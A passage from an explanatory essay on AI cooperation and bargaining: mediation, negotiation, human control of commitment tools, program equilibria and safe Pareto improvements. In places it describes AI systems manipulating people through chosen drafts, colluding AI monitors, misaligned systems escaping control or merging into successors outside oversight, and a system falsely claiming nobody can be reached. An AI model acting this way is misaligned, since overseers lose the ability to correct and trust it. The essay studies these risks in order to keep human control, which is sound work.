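Agreement is also not always the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own conclusions. Tessler and colleagues answer that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They found no sign that the machine ignored minorities. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But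 the machine does not check facts, so misinformed opinions can produce an inaccurate statement.

### Negotiating on people's behalf

Lukas Finnveden argues for speeding up AI-assisted negotiation in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). If AI makes the economy and technology change much faster, governments may have to settle difficult questions quickly. AI systems are cheaper and faster than human negotiators, so they might find acceptable deals among many more parties and options, and people could still read and approve the result. Finnveden also suggests that AI negotiators could explore more compromises. A diplomat who shows interest in a bad-looking offer weakens their side, but if an AI system does so, its side can say it was a mistake. He says he does not know what holds negotiations back, or how much AI could help.

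A negotiator's skill can benefit the other side too. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that the United States would gain if a rival country also had AI that could identify good trades and treaties. This is true of AI that finds deals both sides prefer, but the United States would benefit less from a rival having AI that also works out how little the United States would accept.

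People are already delegating more to AI than the search for a deal. In *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for Anthropic's San Francisco staff, the company's Claude models represented both buyers and sellers. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. It argues that a mediator like the Habermas Machine speeds up mediation but still requires participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would save participants that work but would also turn a discussion among people into one among AI systems.

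### Systems that learn alone

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, offer a different reason to involve people. They argue that most AI development assumes that the environment does not depend on what the system does, that it stays the same after release, and that other agents are just things to predict. These assumptions fail once people, companies and other AI systems respond. In their example, competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, but fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get one.

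Trivedi and colleagues reject the objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict how others will react. They argue that a new system creates unprecedented situations, that people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it, and that there are too many possible combinations. They add that even a correct prediction would not give people a say in the decision.

Their argument supports testing AI systems among others that adapt, but those others can be AI systems or people, so it does not clearly favour human–AI research. It does show why involving people takes continued effort. For example, if junior radiologists learn from an AI system's annotations and senior ones lose practice, doctors may become unable to catch the system's mistakes, even though they still have the authority to overrule it.

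### Approving what one cannot assess

People already have some trouble checking AI suggestions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people's answers with and without AI help on a range of tasks. When people saw a ranked list of the model's suggested answers, their overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions where the model was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison cannot prove that the suggestions caused this drop, but if they did, people were least useful as a check when the model was wrong.

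*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the benefit of AI advice as what the information would be worth to someone who used it perfectly, minus the loss from using it badly. If the information is worth 5 units and the loss from misusing it is 8, the person ends up 3 units worse off than without the advice.

Agreements among many people are especially hard to check. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that it is already difficult to tell whether a statement meant to combine 1,000 opinions reflects what people wrote or includes opinions the model invented. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would first find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. Residents could compare the statements at each stage with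 the ones before, which would make invented opinions easier to spot. However, a view held by many residents across the city but only a few at each table could disappear in the first round.

### The proposal in three scenarios

In the aligned scenario, human–AI cooperation is valuable but leaves much of the problem unsolved. Mediators can help people settle disputes, and better assistants can serve them more faithfully. But the two self-driving cars that both took the autobahn served their passengers perfectly, and the passengers still ended up worse off. Asking the passengers to negotiate every junction would be much too slow. If funders stopped supporting AI–AI cooperation altogether, failures of this kind would continue to harm people.

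The misaligned scenario is harder to judge. An assistance game assumes that the AI system shares the person's score. A misaligned system does not, and it could use the same understanding of people to manipulate them. Suppose people would keep 30 units without a deal, and an AI system persuades them that an offer worth 25 is worth 40. They accept and end up 5 units worse off, even though they could have vetoed the deal.

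A mediator could do this without lying. If six of its 16 draft statements would win broad approval, it could show people whichever of the six suited it best. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper warns that one-to-one coaching by an AI system, which builds rapport, carries an added risk of manipulation.

There are several ways to limit this power. The Habermas Machine uses separate components to draft statements, predict rankings and count votes, so outsiders could check the count even if they did not trust the drafting. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct them, and using other AI systems to criticise its statements. Participants could also add their own drafts. These measures would make manipulation harder, but if the AI critics are also misaligned, they might collude with the mediator.

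Human–AI cooperation can also help people even if the AI systems are misaligned. Finnveden considers a period when misaligned systems have escaped control and might seize power, but people could still fight back. A settlement could then leave both sides better off than a war. People would be a party to that settlement, unlike a peace between two misaligned systems. Whether this benefit outweighs the risk of manipulation depends on how well people can judge the offers they receive.

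In the mixed scenario, better assistance strengthens the systems that serve people, and mediation could help governments agree on a joint response to those that do not. But Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system within days, while institutions often need months or years. If people insist on discussing every move, misaligned systems may make a pact against them first.

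### Whether the skills transfer

The proposal works best if the skills AI systems learn by cooperating with people are of little use for cooperating with one another. The mathematics gives no reason to expect this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents its methods as relevant both to people with AI assistants and to groups of cooperating agents. Its model requires only that one player knows the goal and the other does not.

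Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant is an example of transfer in the opposite direction. It practised with a computer model of a player, built from 18 recorded sessions with five people, and then helped real people. So practising with people may well prepare an AI system to help other software. Finnveden likewise expects some dispositions to improve an AI system's dealings with both humans and other AI systems. One example is caring less about extra resources the more it already has.

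But not everything learned from cooperating with people transfers to cooperating with AI systems. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models which assume players maximise their score predicted real people's behaviour badly. Knowing how people hesitate, forget and make mistakes is important for helping them, but probably much less useful for dealing with another AI system. To find out how much transfers, researchers could train one copy of a model with people and compare it with a copy without that training in games against other AI systems.

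For now, the safest choice is research that depends on limits specific to people. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) studies assistants that consider whether a person can evaluate a proposal and that leave the person in control of the task. Two AI systems plotting against people would have little use for proposals that a busy person can check. But a manipulator could exploit knowledge of which proposals people cannot check, so funders should prefer tools that show people what a deal would do over research that only improves an AI system's model of its user. Companies also have less reason to build such tools, because they can sell assistants that people find helpful even if those people can't tell when the assistant is wrong.

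## Keeping verification and commitment tools under human control

People can veto a bad deal only if the AI systems need their consent. Two AI systems that can check and enforce each other's promises may not need it, because they can bargain without a court or a human witness. One proposal is therefore to keep humans in control of verification tools, which let one party check what another is or what it will do, and commitment tools, which bind a party to a promise or threat. Refusing to build these tools at all would have a serious drawback in the aligned scenario, where they could prevent many of the losses that AI systems cause one another's principals.

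### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player does better by betraying, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The oldest solution, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces to a 1984 paper by McAfee, is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise betrays. It works like the conditional promise described earlier, so if both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting a different program, which is called a program equilibrium.

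The solution is fragile because, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out, slightly different versions written by people in different communities will defect against each other. One alternative is a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but has a small chance, say 5%, of cooperating without running the simulation. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until the 5% case comes up, which takes 20 steps on average. That simulated program cooperates, and each program back along the chain copies it.

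Another alternative uses proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and betrays the opponent otherwise. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other's search. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that a proof would make true. "Both programs cooperate" is one of these statements, because finding a proof of it causes both to cooperate.

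A program's default action also matters. Duclaux and colleagues considered one program that betrays unless it finds proof that the other will cooperate, and a second that cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will betray. They proved that when the two meet, the second always cooperates and the first always betrays it.

### Two demands for 60%

Commitments can also cause fights. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the earlier example, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100 units and a fight destroys 40, leaving each side with 30 on average. If neither system locks in a demand, they split the resource evenly. If only one does, the other will see the demand in time and accept 40, which is better than fighting for 30.

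| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

The delay in verification causes the trouble, because in the meantime A has to guess whether B has already locked in its demand. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has, A expects 51 units from locking in its own demand (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60) and 47 from waiting (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 50). With these figures, A does better by locking in whenever it puts that chance below 50%. If both systems reason this way, both lock in their demands and they fight.

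*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that each AI system can gain by committing before the others, even though the group would do better if they all learned more first. Even a commitment meant to deter bullies can be disastrous. For example, two systems might each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define "fair" slightly differently. When they meet years later, their commitments could then force them to go to war.

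Making the demand conditional does not necessarily help. A could promise to back down if B has made an incompatible demand, but then B could safely demand 60. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) adds that a system might try to show that it cannot be pressured by deliberately not finding out what its opponent has committed to. This is dangerous because the opponent might do the same.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid these traps. It need not hurry, because it can finish thinking before it looks at anyone else's commitments. It could also soften its threats. Suppose each side claims 51 units, destroys whatever the other takes above 49, and then destroys another half unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, which is a small loss. But if both sides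 claim 60 and apply the same rule, they end up with 20 each, less than they would get from the fight in the table. The rule helps only when the demands are nearly compatible. The post's author later found another possibly fatal flaw. An ASI may still do better by giving in to an opponent that committed itself without foreseeing that anyone would give in, so hasty commitments could still be rewarded.

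### Bargains that leave people out

The programs described so far cooperate as separate parties, but Wei Dai thinks AI systems might also merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) explains that two companies that want to cooperate can do either. Trade involves haggling and enforcing contracts, and some good deals fail because each side knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners must then keep watching the people who run the new company. AI systems might avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI system that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they have. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running.

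If neither builder cares about people, an average of their goals will not include people either. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the laws that kept the peace among the machines also protected people's property. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that machines that can merge will not need laws to keep the peace, so people cannot rely on the same laws to protect them. The European powers are a historical parallel, since they fought one another for centuries but still divided most of Africa among themselves.

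Checking a successor's goals may be harder than Dai expected. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged that existing methods for proving that an AI system meets a specification are inadequate for language models and for complex agents that deal with people (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). AI systems' ability to coordinate will probably also improve gradually, which would give people some warning.

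However, AI systems may be able to collude without anything close to a full proof. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs that had only partial information about one another. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma represented collusion, as when two AI systems that are supposed to report each other both stay silent. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removed. Some programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent they would want to cooperate with. For these, every equilibrium was mutual betrayal at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached a fully cooperative equilibrium. When 50% confidence was enough, the transparency threshold fell to 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code.

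Real AI systems are far more complicated than these programs, so the exact thresholds mean little. The more useful result is a theorem about when transparency makes no difference. If each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes (leaving aside randomised strategies) are the same as in the ordinary game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual betrayal.

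### Issuing, reading and revoking a commitment

Humans need to control particular stages of a commitment, starting with who may issue one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Building on this, courts and banks could refuse to recognise an agent's commitment unless a named principal had authorised it. A company might let its purchasing agent commit up to £5,000 alone and require a manager's signature above that. The strict program's success suggests that, by default, an agent should have to show it has authority rather than be presumed to have it.

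Control also depends on who can see the evidence that an agent will keep its commitments. A supplier needs evidence that the buyer's agent will pay. But an AI system that monitors another should have as little information about it as possible, because the simulations suggest that such information makes collusion easier. An inspector who answers to people could examine the buyer's agent and tell the supplier only that it must pay on delivery. Following the theorem, overseers could also keep the ability to replace or retrain one of several AI monitors without the others detecting it. This would work less well if the monitors shared a base model, because each would already have a lot of information about the others.

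Giving people the power to revoke a commitment makes it less credible. Suppose an agent promises to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each side 3 units, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will secretly cancel the promise. The other side still expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from cooperating, more than the 1 it gets from mutual betrayal. But if the victim of a betrayal loses 30 units instead of getting 0, the expected result is 2.7 − 3 = −0.3, and the other side will refuse to cooperate. The problem mostly disappears if the owner has to announce the cancellation before anyone moves. The other side can then protect itself and get 1, so it expects 2.7 + 0.1 = 2.8 units. This is a good reason for the 2026 funders to want commitments that people can revoke verifiably.

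Revocation also makes threats less credible, which is an advantage, and makes it harder for AI systems to merge. Dai argues that a system that people can shut down or change seemingly could not merge with one that they cannot. Dai presents this as a competitive disadvantage, but it is also a protection, because a system under human control could not easily be absorbed into a successor outside human control.

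### Identity and records

Someone also has to track which agent promised what. Chan and colleagues suggest giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, which could carry certificates about the agent and link any sub-agents to the agent that created them. In the 60% example, such a link would show which agent built the successor making the demand.

A shared register could also remove the delay that caused the fight. Each system would file its proposed commitment, and neither commitment would take effect until each system had read the other's. Each would then see the other's demand for 60% while it could still withdraw its own. They might still disagree, but they would not fight merely because they saw each other's demands too late.

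The reliability of these systems depends on the people who run them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Identifiers also need wide adoption, because they are useful only if others recognise them. By contrast, a company can benefit immediately from tools that let staff block or undo its own agents' actions, even if few others have such tools. But nobody can undo a physical injury, and people may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect to be able to reverse mistakes.

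### Promises that outsiders can check

Some commitments can be checked without looking inside an AI system. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that other players or an outside observer can check afterwards from what happened. They use these promises to construct safe Pareto improvements, but such promises are useful more generally.

In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both announce claims, they eventually share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each. A country's promise to keep its ships at home is easy to check, whatever its leaders or their AI advisers are thinking. The countries could also agree to act on the result of a public random draw, and anyone could confirm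 that they had done so.

Courts or the risk of a bad reputation could enforce such promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that any outside enforcement seems to require promises that outsiders can check. This suits the aim of human control, because AI systems that depend on courts still need people, while systems that can verify each other's code do not.

Punishment after the event has limits, though. If breaking a promise gains 10 units and observers catch 80% of breaches, the penalty must exceed 12.5 units to deter it. No penalty will deter a system that expects the breach to leave courts unable to punish it. AI systems could also enforce promises among themselves through reputation, without human involvement.

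### What control is worth under sign uncertainty

When it is unclear whether helping AI systems cooperate will do good or harm, human control of the tools is attractive because it lets people postpone the decision to help. A researcher who publishes a technique for making peace between AI systems has to make that decision before knowing whether the systems will serve people. People who control the tools can decide case by case, when they may know more. They could approve a truce between two misaligned systems whose war would kill bystanders, and reject a pact in which the systems hide each other's sabotage.

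In the first section's example, better cooperation was worth +12 units to people in the aligned scenario and −3 in one version of the misaligned scenario. Suppose human control delays some good deals, reducing the gain to 10, but prevents the whole loss of 3. Control then leaves people 2 units worse off in the aligned scenario and 3 better off in the misaligned one, so it is worth having if the chance of the aligned scenario is below 60%. If it prevents only a third of the loss, the chance has to be below about 33%. The case for control therefore depends heavily on how well it would work against systems that try to escape it.

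### Systems that build their own tools

Capable AI systems may not need verification and commitment tools made by people. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* predicts that they will develop new ways of making and verifying commitments while they prepare to negotiate. AI systems can already do some of the technical work. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models took about two months to write most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. But the researchers designed the definitions and main statements, and the proofs are about short programs, not neural networks.

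AI systems can also collude without formal tools. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, according to the reports that Duclaux and colleagues cite. Controlling commitment devices would do little to prevent this kind of collusion, but limiting what agents can learn about one another might do more.

AI systems would find it harder to build a joint successor in secret, because they would need chips, electricity and a place to run it. As long as people control the data centres, they have some chance of noticing and stopping it. If misaligned systems already control the hardware, human control over commitments is useless. The proposal therefore helps most early on, while AI systems still depend on human-controlled infrastructure.

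### Slow approval and rival states

Human approval takes time, and a person who receives too many requests will stop reading them. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore frequent alerts and trust automated systems too readily. Approving general rules in advance would help. For example, a government could forbid its AI negotiator to make any binding demand before it has read the other side's, but otherwise let it negotiate freely.

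But a side that waits for a signature can lose to one that does not. In the table above, a system that needs a signature gets 40 units whenever its rival locks in a demand first. Governments and companies would be tempted to drop the requirement, and in the mixed scenario the systems that serve people would be the ones waiting. Control works much better if all sides accept it and can check that the others have too.

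Bucknall and colleagues find that verification research and shared protocols are among the more suitable areas for rival states to cooperate on. Most verification research develops ways to confirm claims a state has already made, so it is unlikely to make anyone's AI more powerful. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used probably would not help anyone train a better model. States can also limit what inspectors learn. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

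Cooperation still carries risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a state could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying people to find flaws.

For a funder who worries about collusion, tools that measure computing power are safer than tools that make agents' intentions readable. Two AI systems could use measurements of computing power to check a promise about hardware, but would learn little from them about whether they could trust each other to keep a secret.

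### Abuse by those in control

Human control of these tools may protect people from AI systems but still let some people abuse others. Whoever runs the register or can revoke commitments will have a great deal of power. A government could use identity records to find whistleblowers, and a company could cancel its rivals' contracts. Chan and colleagues note that businesses may also design agents' communication systems for their own benefit, for instance by making it hard for agents to block advertising.

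Dividing the powers reduces this risk. One organisation could know who owns an agent, another could record its promises, and a court could decide when either must release information. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold identities privately, and they accept that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. But each additional body that must agree slows approval, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest controls for commitments that could do great or irreversible harm.

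### When nobody is left to approve

A strict rule could also prevent an AI system from making a useful commitment after a catastrophe. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody could give that approval, so the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal (a decoy that draws threats away from what it really values), even if this would prevent further destruction. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting people is impossible, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment.

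The exception seems reasonable if it stays that narrow. A misaligned system would have a motive to cut its own communications and claim that it could not reach anyone, so developers should decide in advance what evidence would be enough to trigger the exception. They should also limit what the system may do under it. If the system may adopt a decoy goal but may not make pacts, build a successor or remove its off switch, it has little to gain by falsely claiming that everyone is dead.

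## Safe Pareto improvements as a default for avoiding conflict

The decoy goal that DiGiovanni would let a surviving AI system adopt is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Most ways of preventing a fight require the parties to agree on something difficult, such as what a fair division would be. With an SPI, they only have to agree to make a breakdown in talks less destructive, so they can still disagree about what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, as a rough historical precedent.

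### Sending leaders instead of armies

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country chooses whether to have an army and whether to demand the desert or give it up. A country with an army can invade one without, so both arm themselves. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

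Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. The parliaments do not know what the commissions will do, and may not even be able to assign probabilities to it, but they can change the commissions' instructions. Each parliament tells its commission to raise no army, to choose only between sending its leader to demand the desert and giving the desert up, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as the war. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones. Otherwise the commission raises an army and demands the desert.

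The commissions face the same choice as before with the same rewards, so they should make the same decisions. A commission that would have backed down still does, but if they would have gone to war, two leaders who have no armies quarrel over the desert instead.

To state this formally, let Γ be the original game and Γ′ the game that the new instructions create. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives reach in Γ, and uᵢ is how much principal i really values an outcome, whatever i has told its representative. Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty,

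uᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal i.

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a broader definition that does not require a new game. It defines an SPI as any rule f for changing strategies such that uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every combination p of original strategies in some range.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need to assume two things about the representatives. First, they ignore any option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and would play the same way if that option did not exist. Second, they play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the options and rescaling each player's scores turns one into the other.

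The assumption about isomorphic games is more questionable. A human commission might find it hard to fear a quarrel between leaders as much as a war, even if its pay depended on doing so. The assumption is more plausible for software whose goals people can set precisely, but nobody can yet set an AI system's goals that precisely.

Sometimes one side can create an SPI alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource, and the second robot wastes time guarding it because the first would steal it. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second can stop guarding and both robots get more done. The first robot's owner also has to adjust its goals so that it chooses between two possible projects exactly as before. Otherwise the other owner might worry that the new arrangement favours the wrong project.

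### Honouring a simulated war

Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units, and each can demand 60 or settle for 40. If both demand 60, they fight a war that destroys 60 units, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 40, so each gets 20 on average. Under the SPI, they replace the war with a simulation that both trust and give all 100 units to the simulated winner, so each gets 50 on average.

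| | B demands 60 | B settles for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | Real war: 20 each. Simulated war: 50 each | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| **A settles for 40** | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 50 each |

If the simulation picks the side that would have won the real war, neither side regrets the change, because the winner gets 100 units instead of 40 and the loser gets nothing either way.

The two systems may both reject an even split if each is confident that the other will back down. Suppose each thinks there is a 90% chance of this. Each then expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 units from demanding 60, which is more than it would get from an even split. They cannot both be right, and each has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, treat this kind of disagreement as the main obstacle to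 ordinary deals. A simulated war avoids this obstacle because it raises the number of units each system expects from 56 to 59 without requiring either to change its estimate.

Each system also has to commit to making its demands as if a clash would still mean a real war and leave it with 20. In that case, A gains by demanding 60 only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is below one in three. If A instead counts a clash as worth 50, demanding 60 is better whatever B does. Both systems would then demand 60 every time, and the change would no longer be safe, because a system whose rival would otherwise have backed down would get 50 instead of 60.

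Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the need to pretend by ensuring that a clash really harms both players. They use a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Nobody would normally concede, but it produces the largest total payoff.

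Before playing, both players write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They commit to particular moves and payments for each combination of words. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8 units. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. In every combination, each player's score moves halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. Because this halves all the gaps between scores, each player has the same reasons as before to write one word or the other.

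If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they actually crash. They could agree on something less painful, but that would make daring more tempting. So this kind of SPI cannot remove all the harm.

In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) were considerably more frequent and larger when players could pay each other than under earlier methods. They also prove that if the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write, SPIs exist in essentially every game that is not pure conflict. Two AI systems would need a willing buyer with enough money to do this, which gives people one way to keep some influence over the arrangement.

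### Decoys for threats

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm from threats, much as a simulated war reduces the harm from fighting. Suppose B demands 10 units from A and threatens to destroy something worth 40 units to A if A refuses. B would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat, and A gives in 70% of the time. B expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 units, and A expects to lose 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 units.

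Now suppose A builds a worthless monument and comes to care about it as much as it cares about the real target. B would lose slightly less by knocking down the monument than by attacking the real target, say 4.9 units. If A is just as likely to give in, B expects to gain 5.53 units from threatening the monument, so it will prefer that threat. By A's original values, its expected loss falls from 19 units to 7, because A loses nothing of real value when it refuses.

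The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that A only needs to respond to threats against the monument as it would to equally credible threats against the real target, without changing its preferences in general. B could exploit A if A gave in more often over the monument, and would go back to threatening the real target if A gave in less often. B may also doubt that A cares about a monument, so A might have to make the monument noticeably easier for B to threaten to compensate for the risk.

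This could be the most valuable kind of SPI for people, because an AI system that cares about human lives gives its rivals a reason to threaten those lives. A decoy would remove much of that reason without making the system care less about them.

### A floor under each party's losses

Everyone is better off if everyone uses an SPI, but a party might still do better by staying out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) investigates when each party would choose to take part. The players submit programs that read each other, as in the previous section, but each may be wrong about what the other will submit.

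In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, while slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If each assistant expects the other to give way, both insist on their own principal's favourite slot and the meeting does not happen.

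A renegotiating program deals with this as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its ordinary strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their ordinary strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it compares the improvement it would accept with the one the other program would accept.
4. If the two match, both programs carry out the improvement. If not, they go ahead with the original outcome.

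If both programs would accept slot 3 after a clash, each principal gets 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always do at least as well, by their own expectations, with some program that is willing to renegotiate. The proof assumes each player is certain that nobody will punish this willingness. This means that if no renegotiation happens, the other program must treat the renegotiating program exactly as it would have treated that program's ordinary strategy.

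However, one program might accept only slot 1 and the other only slot 2. To make a match more likely, each program can list a set of acceptable outcomes, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap.

This leads to the main theorem. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A player's floor is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome:

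floorᵢ = the minimum of uᵢ(a) over all efficient outcomes a.

In the scheduling example, the floor is 1 for each principal. Suppose the programs that players think best would leave someone below the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can add certain fallback outcomes to its list without expecting to lose anything, and that if all players do this, everyone gets at least their floor. The fallbacks give the other player no more than the higher of its floor and what it would have got anyway, so it has little to gain by bargaining harder to reach them.

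The theorem also requires each player to be certain that, if it adds these fallbacks, the other will either leave its own list unchanged or change it only by accepting some of the same fallbacks. The players must also know each other's payoffs, read each other's code perfectly and choose their programs at the same time. Finally, a player that expects the same payoff with or without a fallback must choose to add it.

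DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation does not guarantee a payoff above the floor. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each principal 2 on average, but renegotiation may leave them with barely more than 1, even after many rounds that each improve the outcome for both. This can happen if each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, so both concede as little as possible and wait.

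The floor depends on which deals are possible. If the two systems dividing 100 units could only agree on splits between 60–40 and 40–60, the floor would be 40, twice the average of 20 that each gets from a real war. But if one system could end up with everything, as it can after a simulated war, the floor is 0, which is less than each gets on average from a real war. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the systems will agree to the simulated war and get 50 each.

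Safe Pareto improvements are mainly useful for avoiding wars that are worse than surrender. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton present them as a way to avoid catastrophic failures in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If a war would leave both systems at −100, guaranteeing each at least 0 is a very large improvement.

### Why a party might refuse

In a 2026 post, the Center on Long-Term Risk sets out three obstacles. The most obvious is that an SPI might encourage higher demands. If B knows a clash will lead only to a simulation, it might demand 90 units instead of 60, much as people with insurance may take less care. A could then be worse off than if it had refused to take part.

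Another obstacle is that a party may reject SPIs to seem aggressive. If it refuses to make a war less destructive, its rivals may conclude that it does not fear one and give way. A system that accepts SPIs might look weak, and rivals that do not accept them might press it harder.

The parties may also want different SPIs. A system with a strong army would prefer a simulated war, while one with a weak army would prefer to toss a coin. If each insists on its choice, they have to bargain over which SPI to use, and if they fail to agree, they fight the war the SPI was meant to prevent.

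DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem deals with all three obstacles only if its assumptions hold, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists several doubts about them. Parties may judge one another by crude signs, such as whether a rival uses SPIs, rather than by reading its whole program. The published algorithm also offers its fallback to opponents that have bargained harder, which invites exploitation. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would probably solve this, but it has not yet confirmed the details. It has also found in unpublished work that the core argument does not seem to require the parties to choose simultaneously, but this result still needs checking.

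Perhaps the hardest requirement is that each party can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. To know that the SPI has not led B to demand more, A needs to know what B would have demanded without it. Surrogate goals might make this easier, because a rival may only need to check that the AI system's goals have changed and that the system is free to bargain for itself.

Caspar Oesterheld's more basic objection is that showing an SPI is better than the default does not show that a party should choose either. A country that can bind its commission to a harmless quarrel might also be able to bind it to demand the whole desert, and might prefer to. The Center hopes to answer this by finding SPIs that improve on any strategy the parties might have used, which is the aim of the work on renegotiating programs.

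### Keeping demands the same

Two conditions are meant to reassure a party that joining an SPI will not lead to higher demands. Participation independence means an AI system makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

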